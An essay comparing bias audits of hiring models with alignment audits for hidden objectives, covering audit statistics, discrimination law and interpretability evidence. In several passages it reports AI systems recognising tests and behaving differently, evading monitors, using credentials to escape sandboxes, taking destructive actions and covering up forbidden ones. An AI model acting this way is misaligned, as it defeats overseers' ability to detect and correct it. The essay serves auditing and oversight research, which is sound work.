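After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that has a million conversations a day could still fail in nearly 1,000 of them. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures on Anthropic's main misconduct test, but the test had only 100 scenarios, so the model's failure rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 3%.

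Even these limits assume that the trials resemble real use. *AuditBench* includes a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. If one test conversation in 10,000 involves such a researcher, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 conversations include none, in which case the auditor would see nothing wrong. The assumption also fails if the model recognises tests, because it can then behave differently in them. Internal tools are appealing partly because an auditor who understood how a model reaches its decisions could draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried, but no experiment so far supports conclusions that strong.

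### False alarms

Monitoring real conversations avoids some of these problems, but when bad transcripts are rare, most of the flagged ones can be false alarms. If a detector catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, then in a million transcripts that include 100 bad ones, it will flag 90 bad transcripts and 9,999 good ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged transcripts would be bad, and reading them all at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours.

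Filtering may still be worthwhile, because it raises the share of bad transcripts from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, and an alignment auditor may need only one clear case. With a lower false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

Someone has to read the flagged transcripts and recognise the bad ones, because the number of flags alone doesn't reliably show whether there are any. A million good transcripts would produce 10,000 false alarms on average, and the set with 100 bad ones produces 10,089 flags. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one sample to the next, so this difference could easily be chance. Bad transcripts are hard to recognise if the model's replies look innocent.

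Bias auditors mostly avoid this problem because they don't have to identify which individual decisions were biased. Noise in a model's decisions tends to cancel out over many pairs of résumés, while the gap remains.

The same arithmetic applies to audits of whole models. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and an audit finds 58% of them, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*'s original comparison. Nobody has measured a false-alarm rate there, so this example assumes 5%. The audit would correctly flag 29 models and wrongly flag about 48. Of the models it cleared, 2.3% would have a hidden objective, compared with 5% of all models before the audit, so a clean report would be useful but far from proof of safety. If hidden objectives were more common, both flagged and cleared models would be more likely to have one.

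### Two legal theories of discrimination

A bias auditor at least has legal tests to apply, although in the United States they are changing quickly. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, supports two kinds of claim. The first is disparate treatment, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as an employer intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The second is disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on one group. This can be unlawful without proof of intent.

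Matched résumés best fit a claim of disparate treatment, because they show whether the decision would have been different under another name. But a model's sensitivity to names doesn't by itself show what the employer intended. Selection rates best fit a claim of disparate impact, though lawyers can also use statistics as evidence of intent.

The usual test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

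Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 49% of another. The ratio is 49 / 60, or 0.82, so the employer passes despite an 11-point gap. If the rates were 10% and 7%, the ratio would be 0.70 and the employer would fail, although the gap is only 3 points. Counting rejections instead of selections can also change the result. In the first example, the employer rejects 40% of one group and 51% of the other, so the ratio is 40 / 51, or 0.78, and the employer would fail.

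The gaps of up to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study could therefore pass or fail depending on how selective the model was. An 11-point gap gives a ratio of 0.76, which fails, if the average acceptance rate is 40%, and 0.87, which passes, if the average is 80%.

The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 49% aren't significantly different, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the ratio is still 0.82. Gaebler and colleagues calculated ratios for their 801 real applicants, more than most employers would have for one kind of job, and the estimates were still imprecise.

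### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, and the result must be public. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, but notes that the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender.

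An employer that publishes its ratio has complied with the law, even if the ratio shows a large disparity. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, although the published figure might help someone suing under another law. Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months.

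Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

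An impact ratio and a matched-name test can disagree without either being wrong. A model that ignores names but favors graduates of certain colleges might pass the matched-name test and have a poor impact ratio. A model that gives a bonus to Black-sounding names might have an excellent impact ratio if the bonus offsets a difference in some other qualification. An audit under Local Law 144 wouldn't catch the second model, even though names affect its decisions.

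### The retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes the executive order that began this, which aims to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". A letter from Representative Bobby Scott cites a September 2025 news report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would close workers' disparate-impact charges. In July 2026 the Education Department also stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

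The fullest legal argument for this policy is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It mainly argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution forbids. On this view, unequal effects should count only as evidence of likely intent. The opinion would treat common selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

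In October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the Uniform Guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The EEOC planned to complete the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Employers' obligations generally stay the same until a final rule takes effect.

Title VII hasn't changed. National Law Review describes the Justice Department's opinion as an executive-branch position, not a statute or a court decision, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. In contrast to the department, some states are strengthening protections against disparate impact. New Jersey has written disparate-impact liability into rules that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

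Another EEOC proposal would end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, which could remove the main federal duty to collect applicants' race and sex. Without those records, many employers couldn't calculate an impact ratio. They could still run matched-résumé tests, because the auditor chooses the names. These tests also fit the EEOC's new enforcement plan, which favours disparate-treatment claims, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. The agency might be as interested in a gap that favours Black or female candidates, like the gaps in the hiring study, as in one in the other direction.

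### Sensitive data in Europe

In the European Union, an auditor may not be allowed to use the necessary data at all. European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems and need such data to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analyses that original version.

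The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It explains that biases can arise there too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be "necessary", but lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity".

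Under the new rule, Article 4a of the EU AI Act, an organisation may use the data only if it cannot effectively detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the data, control access, keep other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The extension does not require organisations to look for bias, but providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so.

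The condition about other data probably favours matched résumés and the kind of edit that Karvonen and Marks used, since they learned their race and gender directions from invented scenarios. It would be harder to meet for a study like Ahsan and Wallace's, which used real patients' recorded race, although an auditor could argue that invented records don't capture how race appears in real ones. If an auditor uses a probe to guess real applicants' ethnicity from a model's activations, the guesses may themselves be sensitive data, even if nobody asked the applicants for their ethnicity.

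### Internal evidence of discrimination

A probe that finds race in a hiring model's activations doesn't show discrimination, since a model can encode race without using it. Title VII concerns what employers do to people "because of" their race or sex. If changing an applicant's name never changes the decision, it is hard to see how evidence that the model encodes race would strengthen a claim.

Internal evidence is more useful when outcomes are unequal and the cause is disputed. Karvonen and Marks's evidence that the models treated a historically Black college as a sign of race could matter legally. In National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds 2012 Criminal Conviction Guidance* (2026), the EEOC's chair says job requirements remain unlawful if they are "proxies for intentional discrimination".

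An edited model could also serve as the alternative that a disparate-impact plaintiff has to identify. The Office of Legal Counsel regards an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative as grounds for inferring that its stated reasons are a pretext. If a vendor offers two versions of a screening model that predict job performance equally well, and one has a much smaller racial gap, an employer that rejects that version without a reason gives a court some evidence of discriminatory intent. Showing that the versions are equally effective is hard, because a small drop in the edited model's score on a general knowledge test such as MMLU doesn't establish how well it chooses employees.

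In court, the other side's experts could challenge interpretability evidence on many grounds. Lan and colleagues cite research suggesting that several different internal explanations can match the same behaviour equally well. They also warn that changing how an effect is measured, such as by using probabilities instead of raw scores, can reverse the ranking of a model's parts by importance. They suggest repeating a method on a randomised model or with scrambled labels, to check that the finding disappears, and testing explanations on new inputs. These are sensible minimum requirements for evidence in court. However, Lan and colleagues don't want a fixed checklist, because a study that passes one may look more rigorous than it is.

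A matched-name test is much easier to defend because nobody has to accept a theory of how the model works, though the parties might argue about whether the prompts were realistic.

### Editing on a protected attribute

Removing race from a model requires finding it first, so an employer could fix one legal problem and create another. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates outperformed the others. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit.

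The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case broadly, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, an employer that edits a model to hire more Black applicants takes a serious risk. The EEOC has also withdrawn guidance meant to protect employers who made race- or sex-conscious changes to improve opportunities for minorities and women (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*).

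The edit in the hiring study is easier to defend. It applies one formula to every résumé, without using a record of the applicant's race, and its purpose is to stop names from affecting decisions. The Court in *Ricci* also said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. An edit made before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. However, the edit's developers used race to compute the direction and the neutral point, and a court would have to decide whether that matters.

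Erasure methods that use each person's group, as one version of LEACE does, are legally riskier. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. Adjusting activations by group is similar enough to concern an employer's lawyer, even though activations aren't test scores.

Unlike bias auditors, alignment auditors don't have to ask whether their edits to a model discriminate against anyone. Anthropic's researchers, for example, didn't have to ask this when they suppressed test awareness in Claude.

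### When fairness definitions conflict

Even with perfect measurements, people can disagree about which gap is wrong. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, with 60 qualified in group A and 30 in group B. In both groups, a model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 14 |
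| Total selected | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by one common definition. But it selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. Its selections are also less reliable for group B, which might lead an employer to distrust the group's successful applicants.

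No adjustment fixes everything. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived a formula that connects these quantities within a group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · TPR

Here p is the share of applicants who are qualified, FPR is the share of unqualified applicants the model selects, TPR is the share of qualified applicants it selects, and PPV is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. If the employer requires TPR and PPV to both be 80% in each group, the formula gives an FPR of 30% in group A and 8.6% in group B, so an unqualified applicant from group A is more than three times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified applicants or the model selects no unqualified applicants.

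Probes and SAEs can't determine which of these quantities should be equal. An internal tool might show that the model represents group membership, or that an edit removes its influence, but the table's disparities could all remain after the edit because the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants. Those shares may reflect past discrimination or a biased definition of "qualified", and examining the model's activations can't show whether they do.

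A matched-name test avoids the arithmetic because both versions of each application have identical qualifications. But it doesn't show whether a disparity among real applicants is acceptable, so someone could reasonably accept Karvonen and Marks's measurement of zero bias and still object to the model's selections.

### What counts as an objective

Alignment auditors have a similar dispute about the word "objective", but they have no agreed formulas to choose between. Under a behavioural definition, a model has an objective if its actions tend to bring about some outcome in many situations, and it finds another way when the usual one is blocked. Under an internal definition, the model must represent the outcome in its activations, and that representation must help cause its actions. A model with a large enough collection of habits might meet only the first definition. Another model might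 represent a goal that influences it slightly but almost never changes what it does.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Smith and colleagues' loan model got its bias past a monitor by using harsher language. An auditor could call this a hidden objective to disadvantage certain nationalities, or only a habit of wording. The distinction makes little difference to the applicants, but it matters for predicting what the model would do if the monitor also began to penalise harsh language, because a model with an objective might look for a third method.

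Even auditors who share a definition may disagree about which objective a model has. If PRISM-4, the model trained to favour Russia, criticises American sanctions, it could be promoting Russia's interests or opposing American foreign policy. Both objectives would produce the same answers in many conversations. An auditor could distinguish them by asking about a dispute between Russia and China. That test is easy once someone has thought of both objectives, but there may always be another that nobody has considered.

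Alignment audits also involve value judgements, as fairness audits do. An alignment audit looks for objectives that the developers did not intend, so a model that quietly promotes its own developer's products might pass, although its users would object. A fairness auditor can reduce the dispute by publishing selection rates and error rates together and letting readers decide which matter. An alignment auditor could similarly report the behaviours found, the situations in which they appeared and the tests that failed to change them, without declaring that the model has a particular objective.

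### Who might mislead the auditor

In a bias audit, the developer or employer is the most obvious party to suspect of misleading the auditor, because it wants a good result. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for explaining a biased system in a way that makes it look fair.

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by making many altered copies of the input and observing how the output changes. The altered copies often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that could recognise them. It decided by race or gender on real people's records, but used a harmless feature on the altered copies. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. The attack also worked on SHAP, though less well.

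These were small classifiers for tabular data, and the tools don't read activations. The demonstration is still relevant because the developer knew how the auditor would test the system and built it to behave differently under that test.

A developer can also mislead an auditor without altering the model. A company could publish only the results from bare prompts, which may show smaller gaps than realistic ones. It could also choose the passing score, since changing that score alone reversed the racial gap in Gaebler and colleagues' data. Internal tools offer even more choices, such as the layer, the labelled examples and the strength of an edit. A company could train several probes and show the auditor only the one that found nothing.

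Auditors can protect themselves by choosing the tests after the developer has fixed the model, committing to the analysis in advance and publishing all the results. How much of this they can do depends on their access, which developers largely control.

In an alignment audit, the model itself may mislead the developer as well as the auditor. Independence from the developer then helps less, because a model could recognise an outside auditor's tests as easily as the developer's own. In experiments so far, models that researchers trained or prompted to conceal something have evaded some tools but not others.

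## How developers and outside auditors use the tools

A developer can read every activation in its own model, so how it uses that access is a fair test of whether money and staff spent on bias audits also help detect hidden objectives, and vice versa. People sometimes pitch interpretability as serving both purposes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes the practical hope as finding and redesigning the circuits behind "dishonesty, hallucination, bias, and other negative behaviors". It adds that tens of millions of dollars went into the field, and that early attempts at lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

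### Bias and alignment in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 groups bias with user wellbeing and the company's usage rules under its standard safety evaluations. The model did about as well on these as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also puts bias among the standard evaluations, and calls the results for the whole group mixed. An employer can't learn from these comparisons between models how large the gap in interview rates would be with its own prompts, and a reader can't determine from a summary alone whether anyone also looked for bias in the activations.

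Anthropic also relies mainly on behavioural tests to assess alignment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, as its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic uses interpretability tools for additional evidence, largely because its developers doubt that a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

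Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model. In most of them, the model could finish the task only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and lists interpretability research among the other evidence it uses.

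### Internal evidence about Claude Mythos Preview

*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the evidence Anthropic's researchers gathered with SAE features, an activation-to-text tool and "emotion vectors". They made the emotion vectors by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions.

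Researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to search training transcripts for misconduct. They automatically flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of its activation, which turned up episodes of manipulation and of getting around security. If the percentile was calculated across these same transcripts, each feature flags about 1% of them however well the model behaves, so the flags are useful only for choosing which transcripts to read. In one episode, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. But the feature was responding to terms such as "dishonest", which a human reader would also have noticed.

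Over the five actions before the model did something destructive, emotion vectors showed its activations moving towards positive emotions, from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations, while scores for negative emotions and for rigour fell below zero. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also steered the model. Adding positive emotions led to more destructive actions, and adding negative ones led to fewer. The researchers' explanation is that positive emotions reduce deliberation. The steering gives some reason to believe that a cheerful state is a warning sign, which few people would have guessed from reading the transcripts.

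Steering with features for wrongdoing also had different effects at different strengths. Moderate steering encouraged an action, but strong steering made the model refuse, apparently because the negative associations dominated. A researcher who tested only strong steering would have concluded that these features prevent misconduct. Fairness researchers could make the same mistake with a feature for race or competence, so they should test several strengths before saying what a feature does.

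Test awareness is the clearest case of evidence from a model's internals changing an alignment finding. The activation-to-text tool indicated that the model took the scenario for a safety evaluation in about 6.5% of turns in the audit, although the model's output gave no sign of this. These turns could make up the whole of about one conversation in 15, or they could be scattered across most long conversations. Scattered turns would cast doubt on much more of the audit. The tool can also invent details, so the researchers trusted a concept only when it appeared consistently at several positions.

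Anthropic has used similar evidence on other models. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a research digest, lists unspoken test awareness among the things that natural-language autoencoders revealed before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. All of these findings become outdated quickly. The researchers ran the SAE analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview, and a feature's effects can change during later training, so the results may not hold for the model people use.

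### The interpretability teams' priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that over the previous year the team moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. The post doesn't mention bias in its summary or in the three reasons it begins with.

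Models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less and less. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the problem to grow. OpenAI told her that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintended.

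A bias auditor depends little on a model's written reasoning. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, that reasoning was useless for detecting the bias, and changing candidates' names would work just as well on a model that wrote no reasoning. An alignment auditor who doesn't know what to vary depends much more on reading the model's plans. I think this difference explains much of why the laboratories see an urgent need for internal tools in alignment audits but not in bias audits.

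Lindsey's team also investigates incidents, such as cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which details of the situation led it to act. Bias auditors ask a similar question when they test whether a name on a résumé affects a model's decision. If the investigators can recreate the situation, they can change one detail at a time and count how often the model repeats the action. The CHIVE experiments suggest trying this before using an SAE, because tools for reading activations didn't help agents predict the effects of such changes. So methods from fairness research might help with alignment, even at laboratories where nobody works on fairness.

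Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how the team stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering and turned to "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that resemble the ones it ultimately cares about. Researchers may explore whatever interests them for a while, ideally two weeks. Then they have to find a task that shows whether their idea is true and useful, or try something else. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and Nanda doubts that he learned much from it.

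Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. He credits this success to simple subtraction and thinks ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to it. His account is simpler than Anthropic's, which left open whether the steering had revealed hidden misconduct or partly caused it. But the example supports his argument that a crude method can be more useful than an elaborate one if it answers a question somebody has.

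Nanda's team considers projects that might help AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) go well. It keeps only those that are critical to that outcome, suit the particular strengths of interpretability researchers, and can be studied on current models. A project on hiring bias would easily meet the last two conditions. Its researchers would have trouble showing that it is critical to AGI going well, unless they presented it as a test case for something else. *What Is AI Safety?* warned that a narrow definition of safety would put fairness research in this position.

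### Where the staff and money go

Anthropic's recent staff changes follow the same priorities. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that in August 2026 the company assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. It later postponed the training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 other employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, the delay is meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment with human values. Anthropic's system cards place bias tests under safeguards, so a few of these people might work on bias, though the company didn't move them for that purpose.

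Outside investment in Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, doesn't show how much anyone is paying for safety, let alone for fairness, because the company also helps biologists study a DNA model. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Dario Amodei says Anthropic invested in the hope of making models understandable and steerable, which he considers critical for developing powerful AI responsibly. Goodfire has since announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. OpenAI then discussed buying the company for more than $5 billion while investigating incidents involving its own models, but they didn't reach a deal, according to a report in The Information that IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* summarises.

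Some of the spending reaches fairness research indirectly. Ahsan and Wallace used public SAEs to study race in clinical notes, so they didn't have to train their own. Anthropic uses its natural-language autoencoders in alignment audits, and they also helped explain why Claude treated an English speaker as Russian.

Alignment research on test awareness could be even more useful for bias audits. Models often recognise a fairness test when the applications differ only in the name. A developer that already has a direction for test awareness in the model's activations could run matched résumés with and without suppressing it, then repeat the run with random directions of the same size. If the racial gap rose to 8 points when the developer suppressed test awareness but stayed close to zero in the other runs, that would be good evidence that the model's fairness depends partly on recognising the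 test. The experiment would take little extra work in an alignment audit where researchers had already computed the direction. None of the hiring studies described so far included it, and an outside fairness researcher couldn't do it on a closed model.

The third version of the shared-benefit claim therefore holds in a weak form. Tools built for alignment can be reused for work on bias with little extra effort, but nobody is responsible for doing so under the laboratories' stated priorities.

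### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators of closed models often get less access than an auditor would be expected to have. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). It worked through an API, the interface customers use to send a model prompts and receive its answers, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that it did not assess the model's alignment. Even a competent evaluation of this kind may reveal nothing about demographic bias or hidden objectives. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

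More access doesn't always let auditors publish more. From August to October 2026, METR also did a much deeper study at Anthropic, again about the speed of AI research. Anthropic withheld most of the underlying material as commercially sensitive, according to the Russian article *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели и перевела более 100 специалистов* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. But in its report, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

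OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for overseeing AI. Depending on the evaluation, these assessors can use model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They'll check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

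thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

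Goodfire's part is the closest to the tools in this reference. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, with access to internal signals, to find problems that ordinary monitoring might miss. IT之家 reports that the results will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers and that Goodfire plans to publish some of them over time. If Goodfire found a demographic bias, OpenAI could fix it without anyone outside the two companies hearing about it.

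Access to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, would also be very useful to a bias auditor. Karvonen and Marks couldn't explain why every model they tested favoured Black and female candidates. An auditor could run the matched résumés on each checkpoint and see when the gap in interview rates first appears. If it appears after the stage in which people rate the model's answers, for example, the auditor could look for the cause in those ratings. This test doesn't require reading activations. Confidentiality would also be less of an obstacle, because a table of interview rates contains little that a competitor could use.

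### Bias audits outside the laboratory

Most of the bias studies in this reference that looked inside a model used open models, because anyone can download them and save their activations. These include the edits to hiring and admissions decisions and the work on clinical notes. All were research experiments rather than audits of systems that an employer, university or hospital was using to make decisions, so they show what such an audit could do but not how often anyone commissions one.

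Banks have begun to take an interest in the tools. In October 2026, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed two quantitative analysts from Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability (*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). Monitoring a bank's AI is different from auditing its lending for discrimination, but a bank that can already read activations has done much of the technical work for such an audit and could add matched loan applications with fairly little extra effort.

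An organisation's options depend mostly on how it obtains its model. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could repeat Ahsan and Wallace's analysis on its own records. A hospital that uses a closed model through an API can only change the patient's race in the record and compare the answers. A hospital that buys a finished product from a vendor may not know which model the product uses.

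The law gives vendors little reason to offer auditors more access to their models. New York City's audits require selection rates, which an auditor can calculate without access to the model. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training or internally deploying a frontier model, and would put independent evaluators inside the companies. As Mathur describes them, these rules would let people looking for dangerous models examine model internals. They would help a fairness auditor only if regulators included discrimination in the evaluators' task. They also apply to the companies that build frontier models, but much of the bias that matters comes from how an employer or hospital uses one.

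Federal legislation could also weaken state rules. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law. But thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption in his second essay on pacing AI development. The effect on laws about hiring tools would depend on the federal law's wording.

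Fairness auditors can get some of the benefit of internal tools without new access rights. An employer could ask its vendor to neutralise the race and gender directions in a screening model, and an outside auditor could then test the edited model with matched résumés through an ordinary API. The auditor could find out whether the gap between groups had closed, or whether the model had started accepting more candidates overall, without seeing the activations.
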